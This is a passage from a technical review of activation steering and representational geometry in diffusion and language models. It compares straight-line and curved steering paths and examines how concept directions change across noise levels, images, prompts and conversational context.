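With squared lengths, the semicircle gives residuals of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.15, and the simplex gives 0.75 throughout. Whether or not the lengths are squared, the measured residuals, which are typically above 0.7 and never below 0.4, fit the simplex at least as well as the semicircle. But a simplex contains no path, since shuffling the five states would give the same residuals.

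A concept can have a straight axis and still get a high residual. Suppose the five degrees of curliness lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one axis, and each prompt word also adds 2 units along a direction of its own. The displacement from "straight" to "wavy" is then 2 along the axis, −2 along the direction for "straight" and 2 along the direction for "wavy". The displacement from "straight" to "coily" is 4 along the axis, −2 along the direction for "straight" and 2 along the direction for "coily". The cosine between the two displacements is 12 / (3.46 × 4.90) = 0.71, and the residual is also 0.71, the same as for the middle of the semicircle. But a linear probe along the axis would read the curliness perfectly, and adding a fixed vector along the axis would raise that reading by the same amount in every picture.

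Such word-specific directions are plausible here because the text encoder gives "wavy" and "coily" different vectors, and the words may bring different associations, such as a hairstyle or a type of photograph. For other concepts, the path has to bend in any model. Time of day, for example, runs from the blue hour through sunrise, midday and evening to night, so the picture gets brighter and then darker again.

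### Steering along a fitted curve

Butt and colleagues also fitted a curve to the five states and steered along it. Their method, KANSteer, has two parts. An encoder e turns the activation x at a patch into a single number z, its position along the concept. A decoder γ turns that number back into a point in activation space. To steer by an amount α, the method computes

x_new = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

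If γ is a straight line, γ(z) = c + z · w, the difference is α · w for every x, which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. If γ bends, the added vector depends on the picture's current position on the curve. The name comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). The decoder computes each of the activation's 3,072 numbers with a separate learned function of z.

Training adjusts e and γ so that γ(e(x_j)) − γ(e(x_i)) matches the true displacement x_j − x_i for every pair of states with the same starting noise. A penalty keeps the positions in the right order. The researchers left out the 1% of patches with the largest activations, some more than 100 times the median, because these would dominate the squared error. In their checks, removing the block's contribution at those patches left the requested state intact.

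They compared the curve with a straight line on three versions of FLUX.1, using 600 new starting noises per state. The table gives averages over the concepts:

| Model and fit | Unexplained variance, line | Unexplained variance, curve | FID, line | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.62 | 0.47 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.49 | 0.45 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | 0.54 | 0.48 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
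| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted to the first three states only | 0.69 | 0.55 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

Unexplained variance is the share of the true displacements that the fit does not reproduce. FID here compares the steered pictures with those the model makes when the prompt names each state. The researchers derived the curve for the first three rows from one-step activations and reused it unchanged for the slower versions.

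The straight line and the curve produce the most different pictures between the endpoints. With the line, hair tends to stay straight and then suddenly turn curly, while the curve produces wavy hair in between. For facial expressions, which run from sobbing to laughing, the line moved the one-step model's pictures slightly away from "neutral" when it should have moved them towards it. These results are good evidence that a fixed vector reaches the intermediate states poorly in this model.

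These results are weaker evidence that the model represents the concept as a curve. A flexible curve can pass through any five points, including the corners of a simplex, so it should fit better than a line whenever the points don't lie on a straight line. The curve also leaves nearly half the variance unexplained. In the four-step model, it improves on the line by only 0.04. The poor fit may be partly because all patches share one curve, although hair and background change in different ways.

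The last row of the table is a harder test because the curve was fitted to only the first three states. If each state had its own unrelated direction, that curve should do no better than a line on the last two. The curve did better than the line on average, and in one example it still produced curly and coily hair. However, the averages cover all five states, including the three used for fitting, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from the last two.

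### How much do the fitted curves bend?

Butt and colleagues measured the bend by fitting the best straight line to each learned curve and computing the share of the curve's variation that the line does not explain. This nonlinear share was 25% for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression.

Even a small nonlinear share can mean a large bend. A semicircle traversed at constant speed would score only 17%, because most of its variation runs from one end to the other, and a line captures that well. Hair curliness scores higher than the semicircle, and facial expression scores slightly lower, at 14%. But the measure also counts uneven speed. If a path is perfectly straight but the position along it grows as z³, with z running from 0 to 1, its nonlinear share is 16%. The 14% for facial expression could therefore come from uneven speed, a real bend, or both.

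There is separate evidence that the path for hair curliness bends. The researchers used the fitted curve and the fitted line to predict the average displacement between states. The cosine similarity between the predicted and true displacements was 0.88 for the curve and 0.20 for the line. Across all concepts, the averages were 0.55 and 0.37, so hair curliness is an unusually favourable example for the curve.

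Human age is the main exception. Butt and colleagues describe its states, from "preteen" to "elderly", as close to a line, and a fixed vector reaches the target. But age was also one of the concepts where the curve helped most in FLUX.1-dev. At "middle-aged", the line changed the picture far more than the curve (0.49 against 0.14 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference) while moving it less in the intended direction. So a fixed vector may work poorly at some points along a path even when the path is nearly straight.

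All these measurements concern what block 18 adds to the residual stream, not the whole stream, whose path can have a different shape. If the stream entering the block bends one way and the block's contribution bends the other, their sum may be straight.

### Tests that could tell a curve from separate directions

A quick check is to subtract the average from the states and compute the cosines between them. For five corners of a simplex, every pair has a cosine of −0.25. On the semicircle, neighbouring states have cosines of 0.73 or 0.30, while the two ends have −0.62. The semicircle's pattern would rule out a pure simplex, but not a straight axis with word-specific directions, because neighbours on the axis are also similar.

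Averaging over paraphrases would distinguish those two cases. One could describe each degree of curl in many ways, such as "wavy", "with loose waves" and "gently rippling", and average the activations for that degree before computing the residual. Any directions added by individual phrases would shrink in the average, so the residual in the straight-axis example would fall from 0.71 towards 0, while on a semicircle it would stay at 0.71.

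Averaging can't remove an association that all the phrases share, so a test without words would be better still. A 3D renderer could change only the curl of the hair, in perhaps 50 small steps. The experimenter would add noise to each image, run the denoiser with the same prompt, and record the activations. These should move a little at each step if the model has a continuous curve, or stay in clusters and jump from one to the next if it has a few separate states. The experimenter could also check whether the bend already exists in the noisy input.

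A third useful measurement is the residual at the output of the T5 text encoder. If the five prompts already have the same arrangement there, the diffusion model may have inherited it from the encoder.

### Character counts in a language model

The clearest case of a curved but linearly readable quantity comes from a language model. Text with a fixed line width needs a line break before a word that doesn't fit. To predict the break, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks this count.

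When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variance. A linear probe on the residual stream after the first layer still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high probe score doesn't show that a number is stored along a single direction. Replacing the activation's position in this six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses the curve.

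Gurnee and colleagues explain why a single direction would represent the character count poorly. The model has to distinguish 41 characters from 42, so neighbouring counts need some minimum distance between them. With 150 counts along one ray, the last activation would be far longer than the first. The network also normalizes its activations, which removes most differences in length. Giving every count its own orthogonal direction would avoid this problem but take up 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps all the activations at a similar length and still separates neighbours.

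The extra dimensions also help with the calculation. An attention head can rotate the curve for the current count until it nearly lines up with the curve for the line width, so that their dot product is largest when only a few characters remain. If each quantity were represented along a single direction, the head could only multiply two numbers, and the product would keep growing without giving a natural signal that the end of the line is near.

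The winding shows up in the cosines, which are high between neighbouring counts, negative between counts further apart, and positive again between counts still further apart. A simplex would not produce this pattern. Researchers can check for the pattern in detail with 150 counts, but five degrees of curliness are too few.

A simple formula for such a curve may hold only over part of its range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a language model's activations for character counts with an idealized helix. The fit had an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150 but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. Extra training that pulled the activations towards the helix raised the R² over the shorter range to 0.93. But the resulting model placed line breaks less accurately, with an average error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

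### Steering language models along curves

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest language-model counterpart to KANSteer. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along either the curve or a straight line, and recorded the probability of each answer.

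Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the days. This resembles the sudden change from straight to curly hair. To put a number on it, the researchers measured how far the answers strayed from the probabilities that the model normally produces:

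| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a smooth sequence of answer probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The search didn't use the fitted curve, but the activations it found followed that curve more closely than a straight line did. The R² for weekdays was 0.77, against 0.42 for the line, and for ages it was 0.47, against 0.24. KANSteer has not been tested in reverse. An equivalent test would start from pictures that change gradually and search for the activations that produce them.

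A smooth change in the output doesn't prove that the model has a continuous curve. Gupta and colleagues repeated the weekday experiment in the same model but steered at layer 2, much further from the output. The response came in steps, changing slowly near each day and quickly between days. They also computed how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28, and found seven places of low sensitivity, one at each weekday. Steering at layer 28 gives a smoother response, perhaps because few layers remain to push the activation back towards one of the days.

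This also matters for the FLUX.1 results, because KANSteer adds its vector at block 18 and every later block. Repeated additions might produce smooth pictures even if the later blocks would otherwise pull the activation towards one of a few states, so steering at a single early block would be a better test. The gaps also need checking with natural inputs. Gupta and colleagues found that activations from about 33,000 web passages ending in a weekday formed seven clusters with little between them. Photographs are likely to be different, since hair comes in every degree of curl, but five prompts per concept are too few to tell.

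### Broader concepts give mixed results

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried curved steering on broader traits such as power-seeking and humour, which lack the obvious order of weekdays or character counts. The method maps activations into a space that includes products of their entries, takes a straight step there, and maps the result back, which gives a curved path in the original space. The paper tested it on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

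| Trait | Phi, line | Phi, curve | Llama, line | Llama, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9% | 14.9% | 16% | 47% |
| Self-awareness | 0.6% | 25.4% | 14% | 24% |
| Accepting correction | 2.1% | 93.4% | 21% | 17% |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15% | 28% |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |

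The first four rows show the increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-way question. The other rows show the increase in a score out of 100 that another language model gave to free-form answers. The curve won 10 of the 16 comparisons, lost five and tied one. For rudeness, it did much worse than the line in Llama and much better in Phi. The results may depend as much on how well the curve fits as on the shape of the concept, so this reversal doesn't necessarily mean that rudeness is straight in Llama and curved in Phi.

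Raval and colleagues also measure curvature directly, using the distortion ratio. They train small networks to compress activations into a few numbers and then reconstruct the activations. For 500 pairs of activations, they divide the length of the shortest path through the reconstructions by the straight-line distance between the compressed versions. They treat ratios that differ from 1 as evidence against a flat space.

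That inference has a gap because the two distances are in different units, one measured in the activation space and the other in the compressed space. If the reconstruction multiplies a compressed number z by 3 along a fixed direction, the path is straight but the ratio is 3. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the small networks disagree, whether or not the activations bend there. A fairer ratio would measure both distances in the activation space. On a semicircle of radius 1, for instance, the path between the ends has length 3.14 and the straight line has length 2, so the ratio is 1.57.

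### Is curvature common to both kinds of model?

In both FLUX.1 and language models, intermediate states lie off the straight line, and steering along a fitted curve often gives better intermediate outputs. It is therefore unsafe to assume that paths between distant states are straight in either kind of model. The evidence for actual curves is stronger for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it includes 150 closely spaced values, a distinctive pattern of cosines and an account of how later layers use the shape. The evidence for FLUX.1 consists of five states per concept, and much of their displacement from the line may come from the words in the prompt.

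Even concepts with the same name are hard to compare across models. Age seems to be close to a line in FLUX.1 but strongly curved in Llama, where straight-line distances between ages had a correlation of only 0.36 with distances between the model's answers. But Llama had to produce an exact number of years, while FLUX.1 had to draw a face for one of five broad descriptions. A model that must distinguish 36 from 37 benefits more from curving its representation through several dimensions. If the explanation from character counts is right, denoisers should have curves for quantities they need to represent precisely, such as position or viewing angle, because they normalize their activations too.

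An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues fits that prediction, although it didn't use a diffusion model. They trained a small recurrent network, with no text or token vocabulary, to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley. Its activations for different car positions lie on a curve that folds back on itself, so two distant positions can have similar activations. Moving the activations along the curve made the car climb the hill smoothly, while moving them in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars and then a sudden jump to the end. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the curve and distances between outputs, but they computed those outputs from the activations themselves, so the decoded frames are better evidence.

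Curvature can therefore arise without words or next-token prediction. Whether it arises in diffusion models that take no text is still an open question. The smile vectors in h-space came from such models, but the experiment didn't compare the halfway activations with those of naturally half-smiling faces.

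## Checking whether a direction holds across noise levels, images and prompts

The smile direction may vary with the noise level, the image or the prompt. Averaging activations over all these conditions produces a vector even if the conditions don't share a direction.

Such an average can also hide differences between the directions. If the smile direction is (1, 0) at high noise and (0, 1) at low noise, the average has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so steering with it may seem to work at both levels. With 25 orthogonal directions, the cosine falls to 0.2. Researchers therefore need to compare the directions before averaging them.

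### The procedure

1. **Vary one thing at a time.** Change the noise level while keeping the images and prompts fixed, then do the same for images and for prompts.
2. **Estimate the direction separately in each condition**, using the same method.
3. **Repeat the estimate within a condition**, using different examples. Suppose the true direction never changes, but each estimate includes an equally large error in an unrelated direction. Two estimates then have a cosine of 0.5, so a cosine of 0.5 between noise levels may mean that nothing has changed.
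4. **Compute the cosines between conditions.** Compare them with the repeats from step 3 and with the cosine between vectors for different concepts, which is often well above zero.
5. **Use the direction from one condition to steer in another.** A direction can rotate a lot at a layer that no longer affects the picture.

Some methods produce a subspace for each condition instead of one direction. The angles between two subspaces are called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is found the same way, using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen in their own subspace. For example, the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6) share a line, so their first principal angle is 0°. The second is the angle between (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6),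 which is 37°, or 0.64 radians.

The geodesic distance combines the angles into one number:

D = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)

It is 0.64 for these planes. However, D can be large even when two subspaces share a direction. Two 50-dimensional subspaces with nothing in common are 11.1 apart, and two that share one direction exactly, with the other 49 unrelated, are still 11.0 apart.

### Which changes affect h-space most

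In the most detailed study of this kind, Park and colleagues examined Stable Diffusion 2.1 and U-Nets without text input that were trained on faces, animals, flowers, buildings and ImageNet.

Their method uses the Jacobian J = ∂h/∂x_t of the map from the noisy image to h-space. Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian of the other half of the U-Net, which maps h-space to the predicted noise.

Singular value decomposition ranks the possible changes by their effect:

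J · v_i = λ_i · u_i

Here v_1 is the change of length 1 to the noisy image that moves h furthest, u_1 is the direction in which h moves, and λ_1 is how far it moves. v_2 is the change of length 1 orthogonal to v_1 that moves h furthest, and so on. Suppose an image has three pixels and h has two numbers. If changing the first pixel by 1 moves h by (2, 0), changing the second moves it by (0, 0.5), and changing the third does nothing, then v_1 = (1, 0, 0), u_1 = (1, 0) and λ_1 = 2.

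Park and colleagues keep the top 50 pairs. The 50 vectors v_i form a local basis for changing this noisy image, and the 50 vectors u_i span a local subspace of h-space. Both are local because J depends on the image, the noise level and the prompt.

The paper describes this in terms of a pullback metric, which defines the length of v as

‖v‖_pb = ‖J · v‖

The length of a change to the noisy image is how much it changes the activations at the centre of the network, rather than how much it changes the pixels. In the example, changing the first pixel by 1 has length 2, while the same change to the third pixel has length 0.

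The researchers edit a photograph by using DDIM inversion and shifting the noisy image once, at a chosen noise level. The directions aren't labeled in advance, so a person has to look at the results to see what each one does. Random shifts badly damaged the images, but when the researchers kept only the part of a random shift that lay in the 50-dimensional subspace, the edit changed things such as pose without distorting the image.

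### Moving a direction to another image

A vector v from one image may have little effect on another because the second image has a different Jacobian. Park and colleagues therefore move directions through h-space:

1. Convert v_i to the matching direction u_i in h-space.
2. Project u_i onto the second image's local subspace, which keeps only the part that lies in it.
3. Convert the result back into a change to the second noisy image.

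If u_i = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the second image's subspace is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the projection of u_i onto that subspace is (0.8, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 0.8 with u_i.

This is a weaker test than adding the same vector to every image, because the procedure adapts the vector each time. When it succeeds, the second image has a similar direction, but not necessarily an identical one.

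### The method assumes that h-space is flat

In a curved space, moving a direction from one point to another requires many small steps with a correction after each. Park and colleagues use a single projection because they assume h-space is flat, citing Kwon and colleagues' finding that edits there behave almost linearly. Those edits used vectors optimized with CLIP, so the finding is indirect evidence about the shape of the whole space.

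The pullback metric and the principal angles also assume that h-space is flat, because both use its ordinary dot product. The method therefore can't establish that h-space is flat. If it is curved, a transfer could fail because of the single projection rather than because the images really differ. The earlier caution about cosines also applies, since rescaling h-space can change the singular vectors and all the angles without changing the model's predictions.

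In *Be Tangential to Manifold*, Saito and Matsubara (2025) avoid h-space by measuring how much a change to the noisy image alters the score, which is proportional to the predicted noise. Their metric still uses the ordinary dot product, but applies it to an output whose coordinates are fixed by the training loss. They use the metric to interpolate between images and to correct guidance, but don't test whether images share directions.

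An earlier paper from the same group as the h-space study, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), did find curvature, but in the space of noisy images. It compared paths between 50 pairs of noisy face images by adding up how much the local subspace turned along each path. The total averaged 10.3 for straight lines and 7.7 for arcs on a sphere. Part of the gap arises because the midpoint of two independent noise images has only 71% of the normal noise strength, so a straight line passes through inputs that the network never receives at that noise level.

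### Coarse changes come first and images grow apart

In the h-space study, the local directions changed from coarse to fine as the noise level fell, which is also the order in which pictures form. At the highest level, T, they were mostly broad patterns, and edits changed features such as age or species. At 0.6T they contained more fine detail, and edits changed features such as expression or the colour of an animal's nose.

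Park and colleagues compared the local subspaces of 15 images at each noise level. The subspaces were most similar at T and became less similar as the noise fell. Directions taken from one image and applied to another gave consistent edits at T but often unsatisfactory ones at 0.6T. In the noise schedule they used for the models without text, the image has a weight of only about 0.16 at 0.6T, while the noise has a weight of 0.99. The local directions therefore differ between images long before the images are recognizable.

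We should expect some agreement at T from any denoiser. The input is almost pure noise, so the best estimate of the clean image is close to the average of the training images, whatever the input. The same pushes should therefore have similar effects across inputs. Agreement at lower noise would be better evidence for a shared concept direction, because the inputs then contain different pictures.

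The earlier paper matched individual directions instead of comparing whole subspaces. For pairs drawn from 100 images at timestep T, it paired each direction in one image with the most similar direction in the other. The leading directions matched better than the rest and better than random ones. Averaging the matched directions gave global directions that, after projection onto each image's local subspace, rotated different faces or changed their age. To limit the computation, Park and colleagues summed each channel of h-space over all positions. Their global directions therefore specify which channels change but not at which positions, so they depend less on faces being aligned than a full h-space vector does.

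They advise against using global directions at low noise. At timestep T, where noise is highest, a few directions dominate, and about 25 were enough to approximate the local subspace. At 0.25T, the approximation needed about 100 directions, so there was no small set to match between images.

### The dataset affects stability over time

Whether one direction works at several noise levels depends on the training data. Park and colleagues found that local subspaces stayed similar across noise levels in models trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of aligned celebrity photographs, and on flowers. The subspaces differed much more in the model trained on ImageNet. These models used the same noise schedule and image size, so neither explains the difference.

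CelebA-HQ differs from ImageNet in having one kind of object, little variation in position and a simpler background. To test whether position matters, one could train the same network on faces placed at random positions. If the subspaces became less stable, the alignment of the faces would explain at least part of the stability seen on CelebA-HQ.

### Prompts matter most at high noise

In Stable Diffusion, the local basis also depends on the prompt. When Park and colleagues used the prompt "lion", all the leading directions pushed the picture towards a lion.

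They then compared the subspaces for 50 captions from a standard image collection. Captions that CLIP rated as more similar gave more similar subspaces, especially early in generation. The distances between the captions' subspaces were very large until about 0.7T and then shrank, so the prompt gradually lost influence.

Pooling different images is safest at high noise, but pooling different prompts is safest later in denoising. A vector averaged over both may not suit any noise level well.

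In the earlier paper, Park and colleagues found a direction in Stable Diffusion that zoomed out on several generated images, but only within one prompt. Each prompt had its own global directions, fewer than in the models without text, and some caused abrupt changes. Park and colleagues suggest that the compressed image space, the guidance or the cross-attention may make the geometry more complicated, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

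### Why Kwon and colleagues found more stability

Kwon and colleagues' claim that h-space directions are consistent over timesteps is compatible with the changing subspaces for two main reasons.

The datasets explain part of the difference. Much of Kwon and colleagues' evidence comes from aligned faces, where Park and colleagues also found stable subspaces. Kwon and colleagues' directions carried over less well between images on ImageNet.

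The two groups also obtained their directions differently. Kwon and colleagues searched for a vector that produces a smile in the finished picture. Park and colleagues took whichever directions h-space was most sensitive to at a particular moment. Suppose the two leading directions are "age" and "smile" at high noise and "smile" and "wrinkles" later, and that all three are orthogonal. The planes spanned by the two pairs are then 1.57 apart, out of a possible 2.22, although the smile direction hasn't changed.

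Kwon and colleagues also added their optimized vector at many steps, so its effects can still add up to a smile even if the direction is only roughly right at each step. Park and colleagues shifted the noisy image once. One could settle the question by optimizing a separate smile vector at each of several noise levels and reporting the cosines between them, on both aligned and unaligned faces.

### SCALEX avoids the raw activations

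*SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) similarly distinguishes trained directions from activations read directly from the network. It accepts that trained h-space directions can work across timesteps, but describes the activations that a prompt produces during ordinary generation as noisy and highly dependent on the timestep.

They solve this with a consistency model, a version of Stable Diffusion with a small set of extra weights that let it estimate the finished picture from any noise level in one step. They run it once for each prompt and record the h-space vector. Subtracting the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the one for "a portrait of a woman" gives a direction that turned pictures of a king, a farmer and a scientist into pictures of women.

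SCALEX also tests how much the wording of a prompt matters. For professions such as doctor and pilot, the researchers checked whether the neutral prompt's vector was closer to the male or the female version. They repeated this with other ways of expressing gender and correlated the results with those for "male" and "female":

| Wording | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| man / woman | 0.92 | at least 0.96 |
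| he / she | 0.84 | at least 0.96 |
| "who is a man" / "who is a woman" | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| John / Sarah | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Mr. / Ms. | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The bias measurements are fairly robust to wording, though less so in SDXL. They don't show that "female" adds the same vector to every profession. Testing this would require measuring the cosine between the change from "male doctor" to "female doctor" and the change from "male pilot" to "female pilot".

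SCALEX doesn't show that ordinary denoisers have stable directions, because it uses a consistency model, which is trained to reach the same picture from different noise levels. Zeng and colleagues also added their vectors to an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got the intended changes, but the only evidence is example pictures.

### Rotating directions in diffusion transformers

In *SHIFT*, the first-step vector worked about as well on FLUX.1 as separate vectors for each step, even though the vectors differed considerably. Konovalova and colleagues measured the cosine between the first-step vector and the later ones at each block. It was as low as 0.26 by the second of the four steps, and lower still after that. Random vectors have cosines near 0, but vectors for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.25 in another comparison in the paper. In the worst case, the second-step vector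 was therefore hardly more similar to the first-step one than a vector for a different concept might be.

The steering results explain why this didn't matter much. As before, a lower score means less Snoopy:

| Steps steered | Snoopy score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0 |
| First two | 18.8 |
| Last two | 26.5 |
| All four, same vector | 18.7 |
| All four, separate vectors | 18.7 |

The score of 26.5 for the last two steps is the same as the score for steering only the CLIP summary of the prompt. Changing the text stream that late had almost no effect, so it didn't matter whether the vector was right. Konovalova and colleagues cite a separate analysis in which the text stream's share of the influence on the output fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. Prompts also lose influence in later steps in Stable Diffusion, although its architecture is different.

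When one vector does not work for all steps, using one for early steps and another for late ones may be enough for some purposes. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) studied how reinforcement learning changes the average output of each block in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, another diffusion transformer. The change varied over the steps, but dividing the steps into two groups retained 83 to 94% as much of its energy (squared size) as dividing them into eight.

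### Why features are best at intermediate noise

Probes trained to classify images from a denoiser's activations are usually most accurate at an intermediate noise level. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) explains this with a simplified model of images. Each class has its own low-dimensional subspace, and each image also contains small details of size δ that lie outside it.

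Suppose we add noise of strength σ and the denoiser can tell which class the image belongs to. The ideal denoiser then multiplies the two parts of the image by

class part: 1 / (1 + σ²)  details: δ² / (δ² + σ²)

With δ = 0.2, this gives:

| Noise σ | Class part kept | Details kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 1% |

As noise increases, the denoiser discards irrelevant details faster than information about the class, which makes the class easier to read. But the denoiser also becomes less able to tell the classes apart and starts to preserve features of the wrong ones. The features are best at the noise level where these two effects balance.

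Accuracy peaked in this way on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet. The peak depended on the network learning the general distribution of images. When Li and colleagues trained U-Nets on too few CIFAR-10 images, the networks memorized them, and accuracy only fell as the noise rose. With 4,096 training images, the peak appeared early in training and faded as the outputs began to copy the training set.

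The theory concerns class labels and assumes neatly separated subspaces, so the best noise level for a dog's breed may not be the best for its expression. It also doesn't imply that the direction stays the same on either side of the peak. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) tested this with class directions in a CIFAR-10 U-Net. Directions from low noise aligned well with those from intermediate noise but poorly with those from high noise. Probes were also weak at high noise, so the poor alignment may come partly from bad estimates rather than a real rotation. Estimating the directions repeatedly within each noise level would help to distinguish these explanations.

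### Directions in language models also depend on context

In language models, which have no noise level, the same concept may have a different direction at each layer, and the preceding text can change what a direction means. Lampinen, Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect of context in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They trained a linear probe to distinguish true from false answers to yes/no questions, then applied the same direction at different points in a conversation.

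The probe stayed roughly accurate on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but it could reverse on questions about the topic of the conversation. In a conversation about machine consciousness, it came to score "yes" as the more factual answer to whether the model has subjective experiences. The reversal happened even when the researchers replayed a conversation written by another model, but it was much weaker when they presented similar material as a science fiction story.

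The researchers tried to rule out a simpler explanation, that the direction tracks whichever answer the model is expected to give. They added examples to the probe's training data in which the model was told to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. The reversal still occurred. They also found that steering along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so testing a vector only on short prompts isn't enough.

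Further training can rotate a direction without making the concept harder to read. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A single direction separated reasoning questions from factual ones almost perfectly in the original model, and a new probe worked just as well after training. But the old and new directions had an average cosine of only 0.45. Differences of means, which involve no fitting, gave nearly the same result, so the low cosine is probably not just a result of many different probes being able to separate two well-separated groups. The distinction was easy, since a classifier that saw only the words did almost as well as the probes.

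Recomputing a direction for each input can hide variation between inputs, as it can in *FluxSpace*. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) warns of the same problem in language models that answer reworded questions.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) found that a concept's representation changes with context, but the relations among its representations in different contexts remain consistent, so a concept may be stable in this sense even if its direction changes. Whether this holds in vision models is an open question. One could test it in a diffusion model by recording h-space for the same faces at several noise levels and checking whether faces that are close together at one level are also close at the next, even if the smile direction has rotated.

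## Measuring low-dimensional subspaces and explaining them

Even if the useful directions differ between images, there may be only a few of them around each image. In h-space, about 25 directions were enough to approximate the local subspace at the highest noise level. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the whole denoiser by measuring how its estimate of the clean image responds to changes in the noisy image. Their test doesn't use the hidden layers, so it works the same way for U-Nets and transformers.

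### The procedure

1. **Generate a noisy image.** Start from random noise and run the sampler to the chosen noise level.
2. **Compute the Jacobian J** of the predicted clean image x̂_0 with respect to the noisy image x_t. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so J has about 9.4 million entries.
3. **Count the significant singular values.** Square them all and add up the squares, largest first, until the sum passes 98% of the total. The number of directions this takes is the numerical rank. Dividing it by the number of dimensions gives the rank ratio.
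4. **Test linearity.** Choose a direction v of length 1, move the noisy image by λ · v, and compare the network's new output with the first-order prediction, x̂_0 + λ · J · v. The scores are the cosine between the two and the ratio of their lengths. Both are 1 if the map is exactly linear.
5. **Repeat with larger steps λ.**

The result of step 2 depends on using the clean estimate. Up to a scale factor, the predicted noise is the noisy image minus a multiple of the clean estimate, so its Jacobian has high rank whenever the clean estimate's Jacobian has low rank. Differentiating the raw output of a noise-predicting network would therefore give the opposite result.

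### Low rank at intermediate noise

Chen and colleagues tested a U-Net on CIFAR-10, a transformer called U-ViT on celebrity faces and ImageNet, and DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model trained on a large web collection. They averaged the results over 15 starting noises. Timesteps run from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise.

In every model, the rank ratio was below 0.1 between t = 0.2 and t = 0.7. For a CIFAR-10 image, that means fewer than about 307 significant directions out of 3,072. The ratio rose outside this range, approaching 1 at both ends. The U-Nets and the transformers gave similar curves, which is the main evidence for calling the property universal. For U-ViT, the measured map included the decoder that turns compressed images into pixels, so the decoder may explain part of the result.

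Near t = 0.7, the output stayed close to the first-order prediction in all the models, even with a step of λ = 40. The output was less linear at lower noise, and for nearly clean images the same step gave a much larger error.

### How demanding is the linearity test?

Any smooth function looks linear over a small enough step, so step size matters. A random noise vector with d numbers has a length very close to √d. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result to describe where noisy images lie. At high noise, a noisy CIFAR-10 image therefore has a length of about 55, and a 64 × 64 colour image about 111. A step of 40 is not small, since it is 72% of the first length and 36% of the second.

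However, the test is lenient because it compares whole outputs. Suppose the clean estimate is (50, 0, 0), a step changes it by (0, 2, 0), and the first-order prediction of the change is (0, 0, 2). The prediction is completely wrong, but the actual and predicted outputs, (50, 2, 0) and (50, 0, 2), have the same length and a cosine of 0.998. A random step would also change the output very little, because less than a tenth of its squared length would lie in the low-dimensional subspace. Chen and colleagues report that linearity held even at a strength of 300, more than five times the length of a noisy CIFAR-10 image, which suggests that the scores aren't very sensitive. A stricter test would step along the leading singular vectors and compare only the changes.

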